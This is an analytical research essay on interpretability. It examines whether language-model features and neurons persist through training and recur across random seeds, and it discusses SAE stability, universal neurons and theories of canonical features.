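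The paper doesn't show that universal neurons persist *more* than other neurons, because it gives no comparable rate for non-universal neurons. If 85% of universal neurons kept their activity patterns and so did 85% of the rest, persistence and universality would be unrelated. Someone could check this with little compute by correlating each neuron's activity at 100,000 steps with its own activity at 300,000 steps, then comparing universal neurons with others that fire about as often. Picking the universal neurons using one model and testing them on another would also help keep a chance resemblance between two particular models from counting twice.

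Nandan and colleagues also set the outputs of universal neurons to zero, which substantially changed the model's predictions and raised its loss. They report that doing the same to all the non-universal neurons had minimal effect. If they did zero all of them, they removed about 94% of the neurons, and it would be very surprising if GPT-2 still worked almost normally. The control group may have been much smaller, but the paper doesn't give its size, so we can't compare the damage per neuron.

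Importance and persistence also correspond poorly across layers. Removing universal neurons did by far the most damage in the first layer, but persistence was highest in the last two.

### What neurons avoid and what they miss

Because neurons need no dictionary, differences in how easily an SAE recovers a feature can't create a false link between persistence and reproduction.

Neurons also keep their positions from one checkpoint to the next, so they don't need to be matched within a run. SAE-Track's features don't need matching either, but some of their continuity may come from the SAE's inherited weights rather than from the model itself, as it does for neurons.

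The main weakness of the neuron test is that a concept needn't correspond to one neuron. If one model spreads a concept over ten neurons and another spreads it over a different ten, an SAE might find the same feature in both, but the neuron test could record ten failures. Neurons also exist only in certain layers, whereas many SAE studies use the residual stream.

How much this matters depends on how interpretable neurons are, and in late 2026 several researchers argued that they are more interpretable than the field had thought. The best-known example is Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function. Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and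 colleagues, 2026) also cites a finding that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of SAE features.

If these researchers are right, the universal-neuron results are fairly direct evidence about features. But a neuron with one clear meaning in its own model may still have no close counterpart in another. Only about 6% of GPT-2 neurons pass the universality test, so if most GPT-2 neurons have one clear meaning, most of those must fail the test.

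Correlating whole neurons can also hide agreement between poles. In models like Qwen3, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Suppose two neurons have identical positive poles, their negative poles respond to unrelated things, and each pole contributes half the squared activation. If both poles are rarely active, the correlation between the neurons is only about

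$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_+^2]}{\mathbb{E}[z_+^2] + \mathbb{E}[z_-^2]} = 0.5,$$

where $z_+$ and $z_-$ are the strengths of the two poles. The pair would fail the universality test even though half of it matches perfectly. This hardly matters in GPT-2, whose activation function allows only slightly negative values, but a study of newer models should match the poles separately.

### A stable function carried by changing neurons

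A model can keep a function while changing which neurons perform it. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) followed 169 Python elements, such as `for` loops and the function `len`, through the pretraining of OpenCoder-1.5B. For each element, Wilam identified the 7,373 neurons (5%) that responded to it most strongly and called them its carriers.

To separate real change from measurement noise, Wilam generated two sets of prompts for each element. At any trained checkpoint, the carriers found with the two sets overlapped by about 84%. Carriers at different checkpoints overlapped much less, and the carriers of all 169 elements were still changing when training ended at 2 trillion tokens.

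For the 16 elements where grammar constrains the next token, the model's loss at those positions had already mostly stopped falling after 4% of training. At the end of training, removing the current carriers hurt predictions more than removing random neurons did. But removing the neurons that had been carriers at the 4% mark, only 14% of which still were, had an effect that Wilam could not distinguish from that of removing random neurons. A linear classifier could still identify the Python elements from the model's activations with over 99% accuracy.

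An SAE might find one lasting feature for `for` loops in such a model, while a neuron-by-neuron analysis would find constant turnover. The turnover wasn't completely random, since a neuron that stopped being a carrier became one again at a later checkpoint 57% of the time, compared with 17% for similar neurons. Wilam thinks the best-supported explanation is that many sets of neurons can perform the same function and training moves among them. Cammarata has described another possibility in vision models, in which a neuron's meaning widens to related concepts as its original response weakens, but Wilam found no support for it here.

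This looks very different from the 80% persistence of universal neurons. Wilam argues that the results don't conflict, because a neuron matched across seeds and a large set of neurons responding to one construct are different objects. The size of the set can't be the whole explanation, since turnover was similar when Wilam kept only the top 1% of neurons. Another possible explanation is that neurons that recur across seeds are unusually stable, which is the link we are looking for. But the two studies used different models, data and measures, so I don't put much weight on the contrast.

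Yao and colleagues studied a much smaller group of neurons responsible for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B and all ten seeds of Pythia-410M. At each checkpoint, they ranked neurons by their estimated contribution and looked for the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that passed two tests. First, replacing the set's activations with their averages had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the correct verb. Second, swapping in activations from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number had to produce at least half the effect of changing the subject itself.

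By step 2,000, the ten smaller models had a median accuracy of 97%. The group of neurons then tended to shrink until about halfway through training, and the attention heads that carried the information often changed. But the core of the group was stable. In the typical Pythia-410M run, 85% of the neurons in the smallest group were in the group at every checkpoint after step 8,000.

Most seeds therefore developed a lasting core of neurons through a similar process. These overlap figures compare checkpoints within a run, so we can't use them to determine whether the core neurons in one run have counterparts in another. Correlating the core neurons across the ten runs would be a useful next step, because we already know they persist and the models use them.

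### Predictions that converge and diverge

Other evidence is about behaviour rather than individual features. Fehlauer and colleagues measured how similar two Pythia runs are by comparing the probabilities they give to the next token. For a context $s$, their convergence score is

$$\mathrm{conv}(s) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\,\Vert\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big],$$

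where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are models trained from different seeds. KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so a score closer to zero means more agreement.

Agreement between models peaks early, around step 256, then falls until about step 2,000. It stays fairly high for frequent tokens and function words, such as determiners and prepositions. Models diverge more on content words, and they agree less on infrequent tokens at the end of training than before it began.

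This suggests that features for common grammatical patterns are more likely to recur across seeds than features for rare words, but it can't establish that. Two models can have the same features and still make different predictions, for example if one uses a feature more strongly, and they can also make the same prediction using different features.

The timing of feature formation is a reason not to assume that a feature that persists in one run will reappear in others. In the crosscoder study by Ge and colleagues, most emergent features began to form around step 1,000, midway through the period when Fehlauer and colleagues found different runs' predictions moving apart. A feature could therefore last from step 1,000 to the end of one run without ever forming in another. A less worrying explanation is that the runs learn the same features at slightly different times. The larger models later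 reconverged, which fits this explanation, but behaviour alone can't confirm it.

### Similar development in four small models

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) examined the overall internal organisation of a tiny transformer with 16 attention heads and 3 million parameters. They trained it from four seeds, varying both the starting weights and the order of the data.

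For each token in its context, they measured how every head relates to the prediction of that token. This quantity, called susceptibility, is roughly

$$\chi = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\Delta L_{\text{head}},\ \ell_{\text{token}} - L\big).$$

$\Delta L_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the model's average loss when small random changes affect only that head, $\ell_{\text{token}}$ is the loss on the token, and $L$ is the average loss. A negative value suggests that the head supports the prediction, and a positive value suggests that the head opposes it. Each token thus gets 16 numbers, which the researchers reduced to a map where tokens with similar values lie close together.

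The maps from the four seeds looked very similar. Word endings, repeated sequences and spaces occupied similar regions, and all four maps developed an outgrowth of spaces that follow other spaces. However, the heads behind these patterns differed between seeds. Two models had two induction heads each, which help continue repeated sequences, and the other two had only one. The outgrowth also developed differently. It began by separating from the main body in seeds 1 and 2 but not in seeds 3 and 4.

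This is evidence that training tends to produce a similar overall organisation, at least in a very small model. It doesn't identify individual features that match, and the comparison between seeds is mostly visual. Much of the similarity may also come from the text. In the seed the researchers studied most closely, one axis accounted for 95% of the variation in susceptibility, and a token's position on it mainly reflects the token's average susceptibility over all heads. That average could be similar across models even if their individual heads had quite different roles.

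### The order of learning

Models also tend to learn grammar in a similar order. Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, trained four small GPT-2 models from different seeds and tested them on 67 grammatical challenges during training. After 10,000 steps, the models' accuracies across the challenges were highly correlated, and they remained so. Changing the training data affected the correlation more than changing the seed did.

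This evidence is purely behavioural, and Choshen and colleagues state that models can behave similarly while having completely different internal representations. The models may also agree simply because some challenges are harder than others, whatever features a model uses to solve them.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, found that nine models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, learned tasks in a similar order. They recorded when each model reached a fixed accuracy on each of 91 simple and composite tasks. The rank correlations between models averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. (The paper refers to 45 pairs of models, but nine models form only 36.) The models differ in more than their random seed, so their agreement is in one respect more impressive than agreement between seeds would be.

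However, the order was consistent only when the researchers used a fixed accuracy cutoff, and not when they used a given fraction of each model's own best score. Suppose a model finishes learning two tasks at the same time, one at 95% accuracy and the other at 82%. With a cutoff of 80%, the first task will usually seem to emerge earlier because it is easier. Liu and colleagues also ranked all tasks that a model never learned as tied for last, so models can agree partly because the same tasks are too hard for all of them. Agreement about which tasks are hard is weaker evidence of shared development than agreement about when tasks are learned would be.

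### What the missing experiment would probably find

I expect that in the full experiment with SAEs, persistent features would seem more likely to reappear in other models. Some of that link would arise because SAEs recover some features more easily than others. I would guess that a smaller link remains after grouping features by how easily SAEs recover them, mainly because universal neurons persist so well. This prediction is weak because we lack a persistence rate for the other neurons.

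I also expect most features shared between models to persist, but many persistent features to have no counterpart in another model. A training run carries its weights forward, so a feature that arose from chance details of that run can last simply because nothing removes it. But this asymmetry wouldn't itself show that persistence and reappearance are linked. If 80% of all features persist and 50% reappear, then even if the two were unrelated, 80% of the reappearing features would persist and only 50% of the persistent ones would reappear. It is more useful to compare these percentages with the overall rates, to see whether persistent features reappear more often than features in general.

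The result could also depend on the starting checkpoint. Models make very similar predictions around step 256, when they mostly reproduce word frequencies. If their features are also similar then but soon disappear, early features would often reappear in other models but rarely persist. Later features might do the opposite. In this invented example, the two properties are independent at each starting checkpoint, and each checkpoint contributes the same number of features:

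| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persist | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Reappear in another model | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

At each starting checkpoint, persistent features are as likely as other features to reappear in another model. In the combined data, however, 50% of persistent features reappear, compared with 75% of the others. Researchers should therefore test whether persistence is linked to reappearance at each starting checkpoint before combining the results.

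Groups of features will probably do better than individual features on both tests. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAE features that rarely recur across dictionary seeds still occupy similar subspaces, and Wilam found that information can remain readable while the neurons carrying it change. A family of related features might therefore persist through training and reappear in other models even if no single feature in it does either. Scoring only individual features would miss this.

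## What agreement and disagreement say about natural features

Researchers who call a feature "natural" can mean at least three things. The two tests bear on each meaning differently, and for some meanings neither test can settle whether a feature is natural.

### Three meanings of "natural"

A feature can be natural because it tracks a regularity in the text, such as the difference between Arabic and other scripts, which exists whatever model is trained on it. Reappearance across model seeds is better evidence of this than persistence through training, because the training text is one of the few things that runs with different seeds share. Within a single run, a feature can persist simply because each checkpoint builds on the weights of the previous one.

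A feature can also be natural because the model computes with it. The strong version of this idea defines a feature as a direction with a specific function in the model, a view that *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* disputes. *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, separates these "features of the model" from "features of the activations", which only describe how the activations are distributed. Suppose a network receives pairs of numbers $(x, y)$ that always lie on a complicated curve, but treats $x$ and $y$ as unrelated. The curve would show up in the activations of every checkpoint and every seed, even though the network doesn't use it. Researchers need to intervene on the model to tell whether it uses such a feature. Fujisawa and Kondo, for instance, found crosscoder features that reproduced well but mattered no more to the task than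 random ones.

In the third meaning, a natural feature is a unit that every good dictionary finds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). The same-model baseline gives direct evidence about uniqueness, and comparisons between dictionaries of different widths give evidence about completeness and atomicity.

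Uniqueness alone is easy to achieve. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, has no random seed, so it always returns the same directions for the same activations. Few people would call those directions natural, partly because they depend heavily on the data. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, the median match rate between PCA directions fitted to different text collections was 1%.

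Features can also match easily across seeds when the dictionary is small. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained an SAE with only 15 features on sentences from a reasoning model, using five seeds. On average, 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) matched across seeds. This is good evidence that the 15 categories don't depend on the seed, but a coarse set of categories can be reproducible without being the set the model uses.

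### Features that pass both tests

A feature may persist through training and reappear across seeds because it is useful and every run learns it. It may also come straight from the input, like the single-token features that exist even in untrained models. Such a feature could persist and reappear without any of the models having learned it.

The untrained controls in the proposed design would help distinguish between these explanations, and removing the feature from the trained models would show whether those models use it.

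### Features that persist in one run only

Chance differences at the start of training can decide which features a network keeps. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, trained small networks to add numbers modulo a prime $p$. These networks place the numbers around circles. A circle of frequency $k$ puts the number $t$ at

$$\big(\cos(2\pi k t/p),\ \sin(2\pi k t/p)\big).$$

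There are $(p-1)/2$ possible frequencies. The random starting embedding (the table of vectors for the numbers) contains some of each, but only three to five remain after training.

A frequency's initial strength strongly predicts whether it survives. Ding and colleagues took ten starting embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the other random choices. Survival rates correlated with initial strength at 0.85. They also changed the strength of one frequency before training. It survived almost every time when its strength was far above the others, and rarely when it was far below them.

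With $p = 59$ there are 29 frequencies. If each run kept four at random, a frequency that survived in one run would have a $4/29 \approx 14\%$ chance of surviving in another. It would persist through training but usually fail to reappear, even though every run forms circles. No frequency suits the task better than another, because multiplying all the numbers by the same nonzero factor turns one frequency into another and leaves the addition problem unchanged. Language probably has few symmetries this exact, so features chosen by chance from equivalent options may be less common in language models.

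*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) gives an example from Pythia-410M, where a few coordinates of the activations have enormous values. The three largest at the end of training, step 143,000, had been the top three since about step 4,000. But three models trained from different seeds had none of their top three coordinates in common.

This disagreement is mostly about labels, since models trained from different seeds don't share coordinates. Three sets of three coordinates, each drawn at random from 1,024, would have no overlap about 97% of the time. Matching by activity would remove much of the disagreement, but perhaps not all of it, because the token position and the layer where the large values first appear also varied between seeds.

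A feature may also seem limited to one run because the other run learns it more slowly. The PolyPythias runs that change only the data order or only the starting weights could help separate these cases. A feature fixed by the starting weights should reappear when only the data order changes and disappear when only the starting weights change. If a feature instead appears at a later checkpoint in the run with different starting weights, that run learned it more slowly.

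### Features that reappear but don't persist

Some features may belong to a stage that every model passes through, such as the early stage in which models mostly reproduce word frequencies. These features could form in every run and then disappear later in training.

Other features may look short-lived because every run learns them late. Induction features may be an example, since they mostly formed after step 10,000 in the Pythia-6.9B crosscoder of Ge and colleagues. But the crosscoder covered a single run, and PolyPythias only includes models up to 410 million parameters, so it is unclear whether every run learns the same induction features this late.

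Recording the first and last checkpoint at which each run has the feature would separate these cases. A feature from a passing stage would disappear in every run, while one that forms late would appear in every run and stay.

### Features that do neither

A feature that fails both tests may be an accident of SAE training, a real but rare feature that SAEs recover unreliably, or one of many ways to divide up a stable subspace. The unstable GPT-2 features that Gerasimov and colleagues describe, such as those for words starting with "Tro", are likely to fall into this group.

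The pattern "starts with Tro" exists in the text, but the model may not have a direction for it. A researcher could label the tokens that start with "Tro" and train a linear classifier to recognise them from the activations of other checkpoints and models. If the classifier succeeds on words it wasn't trained on and outperforms the same classifier on an untrained model, the models have learned something about the pattern, but the SAEs lack a separate entry for it. If it fails everywhere, the original feature was probably an accident.

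### Does passing both tests show that a feature is natural?

The strongest evidence that readable features can come from the text alone is from models with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomly weighted versions of the same models. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a language model write an explanation of each. The language model then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens highlighted in a text activated the feature.

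The scores for trained and random models were often similar, particularly for the larger models. In another control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token occurred, and scores fell close to chance. Random weights are therefore enough to produce features that a person could name, as long as each token keeps a consistent vector.

However, the random models' features were simpler. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random models, where most features fired on only one token or a few. Passing both tests therefore counts for more when a feature responds to many different words, such as one for legal language, than when it responds to a single token.

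Recurrence across dictionary seeds distinguishes trained from random models better than explanation scores do. In the random-weight GPT-2 that Gerasimov and colleagues used as a control, explanations could still score well even though few features recurred. Both the random and trained models used the same text, tokenizer, architecture and SAE design, so these alone can't explain why so many of the trained model's features recurred. However, the control covers only new dictionaries for a single random model. Two different random models might agree more when their features are compared by activity, because a feature for a common token can fire on the same tokens in both.

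Comparing models from different developers also tests how far agreement depends on shared architecture and training. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* compared SAEs with about 131,000 features on two models that turn a text into a single vector, one from Google's Gemini family and one based on Llama. About 11,000 features (8%) had an activity correlation of at least 0.7 with a feature in the other model, and about 27,000 (21%) had one of at least 0.5. Some of the matched features were very specific, such as those for mechanical bearings, trigonometric half-angle identities and milkvetch, a genus of plants. The percentages probably understate what the models share, because even two SAEs on the same model, each a quarter of this width, matched only 54.5% of their features.

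The SAE's biases are harder to rule out. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* gives an example in which a model represents blue and red squares and circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four features could learn the two colours and two shapes, with two features active for each object, or it could learn "blue square", "red square", "blue circle" and "red circle", with only one active. The second dictionary is sparser. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1, it also has a smaller L1 penalty, because the total strength for each object is $\sqrt{2}$ instead of 2.

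SAEs with this preference could find "blue square" at every checkpoint and in every model. That feature would pass both tests even though no later layer uses it as a unit. Repeating the tests with more seeds wouldn't help, because every SAE has the same bias. It could help to use SAE designs with different sparsity rules, or to test whether later layers respond to colour and shape independently.

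### Frequency and crowding

Features that fire often may recur simply because the SAE is trained on more examples of them. Song and colleagues demonstrated this in synthetic data with ten clusters of true features that occurred at different rates. The SAE had only 80 features for 800 true ones, and the number it learned for cluster $i$ was roughly proportional to $p_i^{1.4}$, where $p_i$ is how often the cluster occurs. A cluster that occurred twice as often therefore got about $2^{1.4} \approx 2.6$ times as many features.

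The rare features in this experiment were just as real as the common ones, so high frequency can explain why one real feature recurs and another doesn't, without casting doubt on the one that recurs. Frequency is a better reason to doubt that failure to recur is evidence against a feature than to doubt that recurrence is evidence for it.

Frequency also explains only part of the pattern in language models. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent features tended to appear in all nine of their SAEs, but many unmatched features fired more often than features that all nine shared. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, crowding predicted stability about equally well among rare and common features, and adding frequency barely improved the prediction.

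Matches for crowded features agree especially well, with a median activity correlation of 0.95 in the most crowded tenth of features and 0.87 in the most isolated tenth. Having more candidates nearby is therefore not the only reason crowded features recur. The paper suggests that crowded regions may contain important concepts that every SAE has to represent, although it compares only dictionaries trained on the same model.

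### When only the axes are arbitrary

Features that don't recur may not be arbitrary, because the subspace they span can be stable even if the individual axes aren't. Gerasimov and colleagues argue this for the unstable features of GPT-2.

The modular-addition networks show why this reply is reasonable. Suppose two networks keep the circle of frequency 5. The circle lies in a plane, and each network needs the whole plane to place the numbers around the circle. Two SAEs could cover the plane with different features, as in the earlier plane example, but the plane itself would be a natural unit in the sense that each network computes with it.

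The reply is much stronger for small subspaces than for large ones. In a space of 768 dimensions, a fixed plane contains on average 0.3% of a random direction's squared length, so two SAEs are very unlikely to find the same plane by chance. The unstable GPT-2 features, however, fill more than half of the dimensions. A region that large is hardly a feature in the ordinary sense, even if two SAEs agree on it. To defend the features as natural in this way, researchers would need to break the region into smaller pieces that also recur.

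In their synthetic test, Gerasimov and colleagues gathered examples in which exactly one unstable feature was active and clustered what remained after subtracting the other features. This recovered some of the true features that individual SAEs had missed. The same method might work on a language model, but researchers wouldn't know the true features in advance.

A definite direction can also matter even when SAEs disagree about the axes. Suppose ten neurons together compute $x^2$, and the next layer uses only the one combination of them that gives the answer. *activation space interpretability may be doomed* points out that nothing in the activations marks this combination as special. Different SAEs could split up the ten neurons' activity in different ways and all miss the combination. Researchers could find it by examining the next layer's weights. Disagreement between SAEs is therefore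 good evidence against a unique dictionary, but only weak evidence that the model lacks definite units.

### The debate over canonical units

Paulo and Belrose are more sceptical. They describe SAE features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, and reject the idea that SAEs produce a complete, universal list of what the model uses. In their view, researchers look for useful ways to divide the space into categories, which they can then divide further. They are arguing against the hope of listing every feature in a model, which might allow someone to verify, for example, that the model will never lie. A dictionary that omits many interpretable features can't guarantee this, even if the features it contains are real.

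Leask and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by changing the dictionary's width instead of its seed. They add a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. A lower error means the smaller SAE was missing the feature's information, while a higher error means it already had that information and now represents it twice. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 (43%) had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size. One of them responds to "make sure", and its nearest neighbour in the smaller dictionary has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3.

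A meta-SAE tests whether an SAE's features are atomic by training a second SAE on the first one's decoder directions. One trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 meta-features. For example, the direction for Albert Einstein split into parts including science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given explanations of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

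This is decent evidence that many features have meaningful parts. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts it found don't fully account for an Einstein feature. Like any SAE, the meta-SAE is also trained to produce sparse descriptions, so the parts may not be the model's own units. Leask and colleagues say they are unsure whether canonical units exist at all, and they recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

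Paulo and Belrose cite this work as one of two studies that trained smaller ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 and found more than 90% of features shared across seeds. SAEs can therefore agree closely across seeds and still fail to be complete or atomic.

Song and colleagues object to treating inconsistency as inevitable. They accept that perfect agreement is unrealistic, but argue that stability makes a decomposition more useful, even if usefulness is all we ask of it. Without stability, researchers have to interpret each new dictionary from scratch and can't easily tell whether a reported circuit depends on the seed. They want researchers to report consistency scores alongside the usual measures, especially when making claims about causes or safety.

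They also show that their score is related to meaning. A language model compared the explanations of matched features and rated their similarity from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.28 for pairs with cosines above 0.58 and 1.71 for pairs below about 0.11. A consistency standard based on this score would be valuable, but it shouldn't be the only goal, because researchers could satisfy it with a very small dictionary or with SAEs that share their starting weights.

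### The theory of atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* is the most optimistic of these works. It assumes that each activation is a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed list of "atoms", and that no small group of atoms is nearly linearly dependent. It then proves that, if all combinations of $K$ atoms occur with sufficiently varied strengths, the list is unique in a fairly strong sense. No other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer active features, and a dictionary with fewer entries can describe every activation exactly only by sometimes using at least twice as many features at once.

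The condition on strengths excludes the "blue square" problem. One feature can stand for both blueness and squareness if they always have the same strengths, but a single direction can't reproduce every mixture if they vary independently. The proof also needs combinations such as blue with red, which may never occur for a single object, so how far the theorem applies depends on whether real concepts combine this freely.

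A second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small to hold every atom. If atom $i$ is active with probability $p_i$, a well-trained dictionary of size $m$ recovers it whenever

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j,$$

where the atoms are in order of frequency and $C$ is a constant. Common atoms should therefore appear in all sufficiently large dictionaries, even when training data differ. The guarantee is weak for rarer ones. If frequencies fall as $i^{-1.5}$, a dictionary eight times as large is guaranteed to recover only about twice as many atoms, although simulated SAEs did considerably better than the guarantee.

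The experiments used the two text-embedding models mentioned above. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 features. Between dictionaries trained on different text collections, 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for PCA, though only two of the ten pairs of collections were designed to have no datasets in common. These results are hard to explain if SAE features are mostly arbitrary, but they don't show that all features are atoms.

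The theory could also explain features like Einstein. A dictionary that is too small, or can use too few features at once, merges atoms into "molecules" to save space. In one Gemini example, a feature for words starting with "a" appeared in small dictionaries, was replaced by features for "ab", "ap" and similar beginnings in medium ones, and returned in the largest. When the smaller dictionaries could use more features at once, the general feature no longer disappeared.

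This may account for part of the conflict with Leask and colleagues. As their GPT-2 dictionaries grew from 768 to 98,304 features, the average number active at once rose only from 35 to 44. The main experiments on atomic features raised that number from 32 to 128 over a similar range of dictionary sizes. Retraining the wide GPT-2 dictionaries with more active features would show whether "Einstein" still splits into parts.

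Results on GPT-2 give some reason for doubt, though. Gerasimov and colleagues found that dictionaries agreed less when allowed to use 80 features at once instead of 32. If using too few features had caused the instability, raising the number should have improved agreement. The best number for the layer they tested may be lower than 32, or its activations may not satisfy the theory's assumptions, which rule out cases like three atoms in one plane.

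The paper suggests testing the theory on residual streams next. The PolyPythias models would suit this test because the paper also speculates that different models share the same atoms. If models do share atoms, the features that survive every increase in dictionary width should be especially likely to reappear in models trained from other seeds, even after accounting for how often those features fire.
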